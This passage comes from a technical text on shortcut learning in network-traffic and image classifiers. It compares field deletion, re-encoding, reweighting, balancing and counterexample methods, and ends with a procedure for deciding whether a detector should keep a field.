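Randomising all the suspect fields together lowered both models' accuracy by slightly more than the sum of the losses from randomising each of the two groups separately. Each group may have partly compensated for the loss of the other, although the combined test also hid the server name. With the developers' own data preparation, randomising all the suspect fields lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 91% to 59% and YaTC's from 93% to 68%.

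Wickramasinghe and colleagues also gave the models only encrypted data. ET-BERT was barely better than guessing, and YaTC was right about 30% of the time. When they replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, YaTC's accuracy rose to about 40%. This removed the noise but preserved the length of the data, so YaTC had apparently been using the length. For modern encrypted traffic, the supposed content field contributes little, so a classifier has to use auxiliary fields.

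### Automating the deletions

Someone still has to choose which fields to delete. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that chooses them by testing the classifier on traffic from a different setting.

1. Train the classifier and rank its fields by importance.
2. Delete one of the top five fields, retrain, and measure accuracy on a separate verification set from the new setting. Do the same for each of the other four.
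3. Permanently delete the field whose removal gave the best result.
4. Repeat until no fields are left, then choose the version that did best on the verification set.
5. Test that version on a third set, which played no part in the choice.

The researchers simulated a move to another network by replacing the internet addresses and shifting the timestamps in later traffic. They measured a random forest's performance by its macro-F1 score.

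| Task | Original setting | New setting, all fields | New setting, after deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six services over a VPN | 53.9% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| 27 Android apps, a month later | 66.5% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| 25 Android apps, different versions | 70.5% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| 120 websites | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

Deletion helped in every case, but the results were still poor. The simulation also somewhat favours the tool, because the researchers chose to disturb fields they already knew were possible shortcuts.

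The tool did reveal one shortcut that the researchers had not known about. In the Android data, the recorded TCP checksums were wrong because the computers had left that calculation to their network cards. Every packet in a connection therefore had the same checksum, which identified the connection. When the researchers changed the addresses, they recalculated the checksums, and the tool then selected the checksums for deletion.

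The website task shows why no general list of forbidden fields would work. On later traffic from the same network, with the original addresses, deleting fields never improved the forest's score of 59.4%. After the simulated move, the addresses hurt the score. Websites often keep their server addresses for a while, but visitors in other places may reach different servers, so the same field can be evidence for one user of the classifier and a shortcut for another.

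The tool deletes one field at a time, so it can miss fields that form a shortcut only in combination. It also needs labelled traffic from the setting where the classifier will run, and it may overfit to that sample.

### Other remedies

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) divides remedies into those that change the training data and those that change the training process. Deleting the suspect field is the simplest change to the data. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues also tried adding noise to suspect fields and swapping their values between examples, but report that deletion worked best. For models that read raw bytes, randomising a field has the advantage of keeping every later byte in its place, whereas cutting out a header shifts them all.

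Re-encoding removes the harmful part of a field and keeps the rest. For example, BiasSeeker replaces timestamps with time differences. Roy and Minu's behaviour set has a similar effect, because it contains durations and gaps between packets but no dates. Re-encoding works only if the developer knows which part of the field is the shortcut.

The other main remedies keep the field and weaken its link to the label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) compared several of them on UrbanCars, a dataset of composite photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each image also has a background and a second object, such as an alley and a fire hydrant or a forest road and a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images.

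The table includes three methods that need labels for the shortcut. Group reweighting gives more weight to the groups with the worst results. Group balancing discards images until all groups are the same size. Last-layer retraining keeps a network's learned features and retrains only its final layer on a more balanced sample. The fourth method, Last Layer Ensemble, creates counterexamples by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and another classifier to decide how much weight each layer gets. The accuracies are calculated from the reported averages and drops.

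| Method | Usual mix of images | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Reweighting, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Reweighting, only background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Balancing, both labelled | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Balancing, only background labelled | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
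| Last-layer retraining, both labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, only background labelled | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Swapped counterexamples | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Swapped counterexamples did best by a wide margin and lowered the score on the usual mix by less than one point. The case was favourable because the researchers had assembled the images from separate parts and knew both shortcuts. Last-layer retraining had the smallest effect on images where both cues were unusual. Those images made up only 0.25% of the training set, so balancing, which cuts every group down to that size, left about 1% of the images.

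Some of the improvements are smaller than they look in the paper, which measures each drop in accuracy from the model's own average. For example, reweighting with both labels lowered accuracy on images with an unusual background from 82.3% to 80.7%. It still reduced reliance on the background by the paper's measure, because average accuracy fell further.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

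When only the background had labels, all three methods that use labels made the network rely more on the object. Balancing lowered accuracy on images with an unusual object from 86.4% to 56.2%, probably because the object still matched the label 95% of the time after balancing and so became the easiest signal left. Last-layer retraining had a much weaker effect, lowering this accuracy by less than three points.

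Li and colleagues report the same pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ordinary model and by 36 points for a model trained to rely less on texture. The six-point difference is weak evidence by itself, because it amounts to only three of the 50 carton pictures in the test set.

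*MiMu* (2025) trained networks on images with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. The background did more damage than the watermark, and adding the watermark made the networks rely less on the background. If shortcuts compete in this way, removing a fairly harmless one could increase reliance on a worse one.

How much a remedy helps also depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trained models on data with correlations of different strengths and tested them on data where the correlation was reversed. On modified images of handwritten digits, the remedies did not help substantially when the shortcut accompanied the label in up to 85% of cases. At 95%, most of them improved the AUROC by about 5 to 10 points. UrbanCars also uses 95%, so its results may overstate how much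 the remedies would help against weaker shortcuts.

Reweighting and balancing are easier to apply to detectors that use logs, because developers must know which examples contain the shortcut, and the log already records the suspected field. Developers can also make counterexamples by giving malicious requests the user agents of ordinary browsers, much as Machlica and colleagues suggested, but this swapping can produce combinations that no real machine would send.

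### What a staged design can prevent

Designers can also use different fields at different stages. With the Cisco detector's two forests, a short user agent could never cause an alarm on a name that the first forest classified as ordinary. The detector could still miss an attack if the second forest rejected a generated name because the user agent was long. Designers could limit that error too by letting a very suspicious name raise an alarm by itself.

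The Cisco team did not compare its two forests with a single forest that used the same fields, so we don't know how much the staging reduced shortcut reliance.

### The cost of removal

Deleting a field takes little computing but can greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhao, Dettori and colleagues removed internet addresses from simple models of the website data, with connections kept apart, the random forest's macro-F1 fell from 78.0% to 39.4%. That loss is justified if the classifier has to work from other places, where the addresses may differ, but it may bring no benefit on the original network.

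Packet sizes and order are even harder to dismiss. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removed the server name from the input of every classifier it compared, and one of them, LEXNet, still identified about 86% of the connections in CipherSpectrum, a dataset of modern encrypted web traffic. The paper concludes that the useful information in such traffic comes mainly from the sequence of packets. Deleting every auxiliary field would therefore leave almost nothing to classify. Packet sizes are also supporting evidence with an understandable cause, since a website with large images has to send more data than a page of text.

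Gentler methods can have the same drawback. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, so that a model does not depend too heavily on any one feature. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses linear models in which the shortcuts are mixed with real causes of the label. The common L2 penalty, on squared weights, shrinks the shortcuts' weights but can also shrink those of the causes. The L1 penalty, on absolute weights, tends to keep only a few features. If a shortcut and a cause are perfectly correlated, it may drop the cause and give the shortcut all the weight.

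Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how likely the field's link to the label is to last. In the earlier invented example, the tree that used duration was right 95% of the time while the link held and 50% once it failed, against a steady 80% for the name alone. If p is the probability that the link will hold, keeping the duration is better when

95p + 50(1 − p) > 80

which means p must be above two-thirds. For rare attacks, developers should compare the expected numbers of missed attacks and false alarms instead of accuracy.

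### Deciding whether to keep a field

The following procedure combines these tests.

1. Check that the field will be available when the detector has to act. If not, delete it.
2. Find out how both classes of data were collected, and write down why the field should differ between them in real use. Note whether an attacker could change it cheaply. Delete or re-encode a field that only identifies a machine, session or recording date, unless the detector is meant to recognise exactly that.
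3. Scramble the field in the test data without retraining, to see whether the detector relies on it. Then delete it and retrain, to see whether the detector needs it. Do both with groups of related fields as well, because one field can hide the effect of another.
4. Compare the detectors with and without the field on data from another source, where any recording artefact should be absent. Use several divisions of the data and compare the two detectors within each one. Report missed attacks for every attack type and false alarms separately.
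5. Keep the field if it has a sound explanation and helps on the new data. If it helps in some settings and does harm in others, re-encode it, add counterexamples or restrict it to a later stage.
6. After any deletion, repeat steps 3 and 4 for the fields that have moved up the importance ranking.

When a detector has hundreds of fields, it may be easier to start with those there is a good reason to use. *ProtoTab* (2026) does this for encrypted traffic. It defines in advance what an outside observer may legitimately use, such as general header fields, packet order, direction and timing, and excludes fields that identify the endpoints. Developers would still have to test the permitted fields, because a general header field such as time-to-live can reveal where a machine was.
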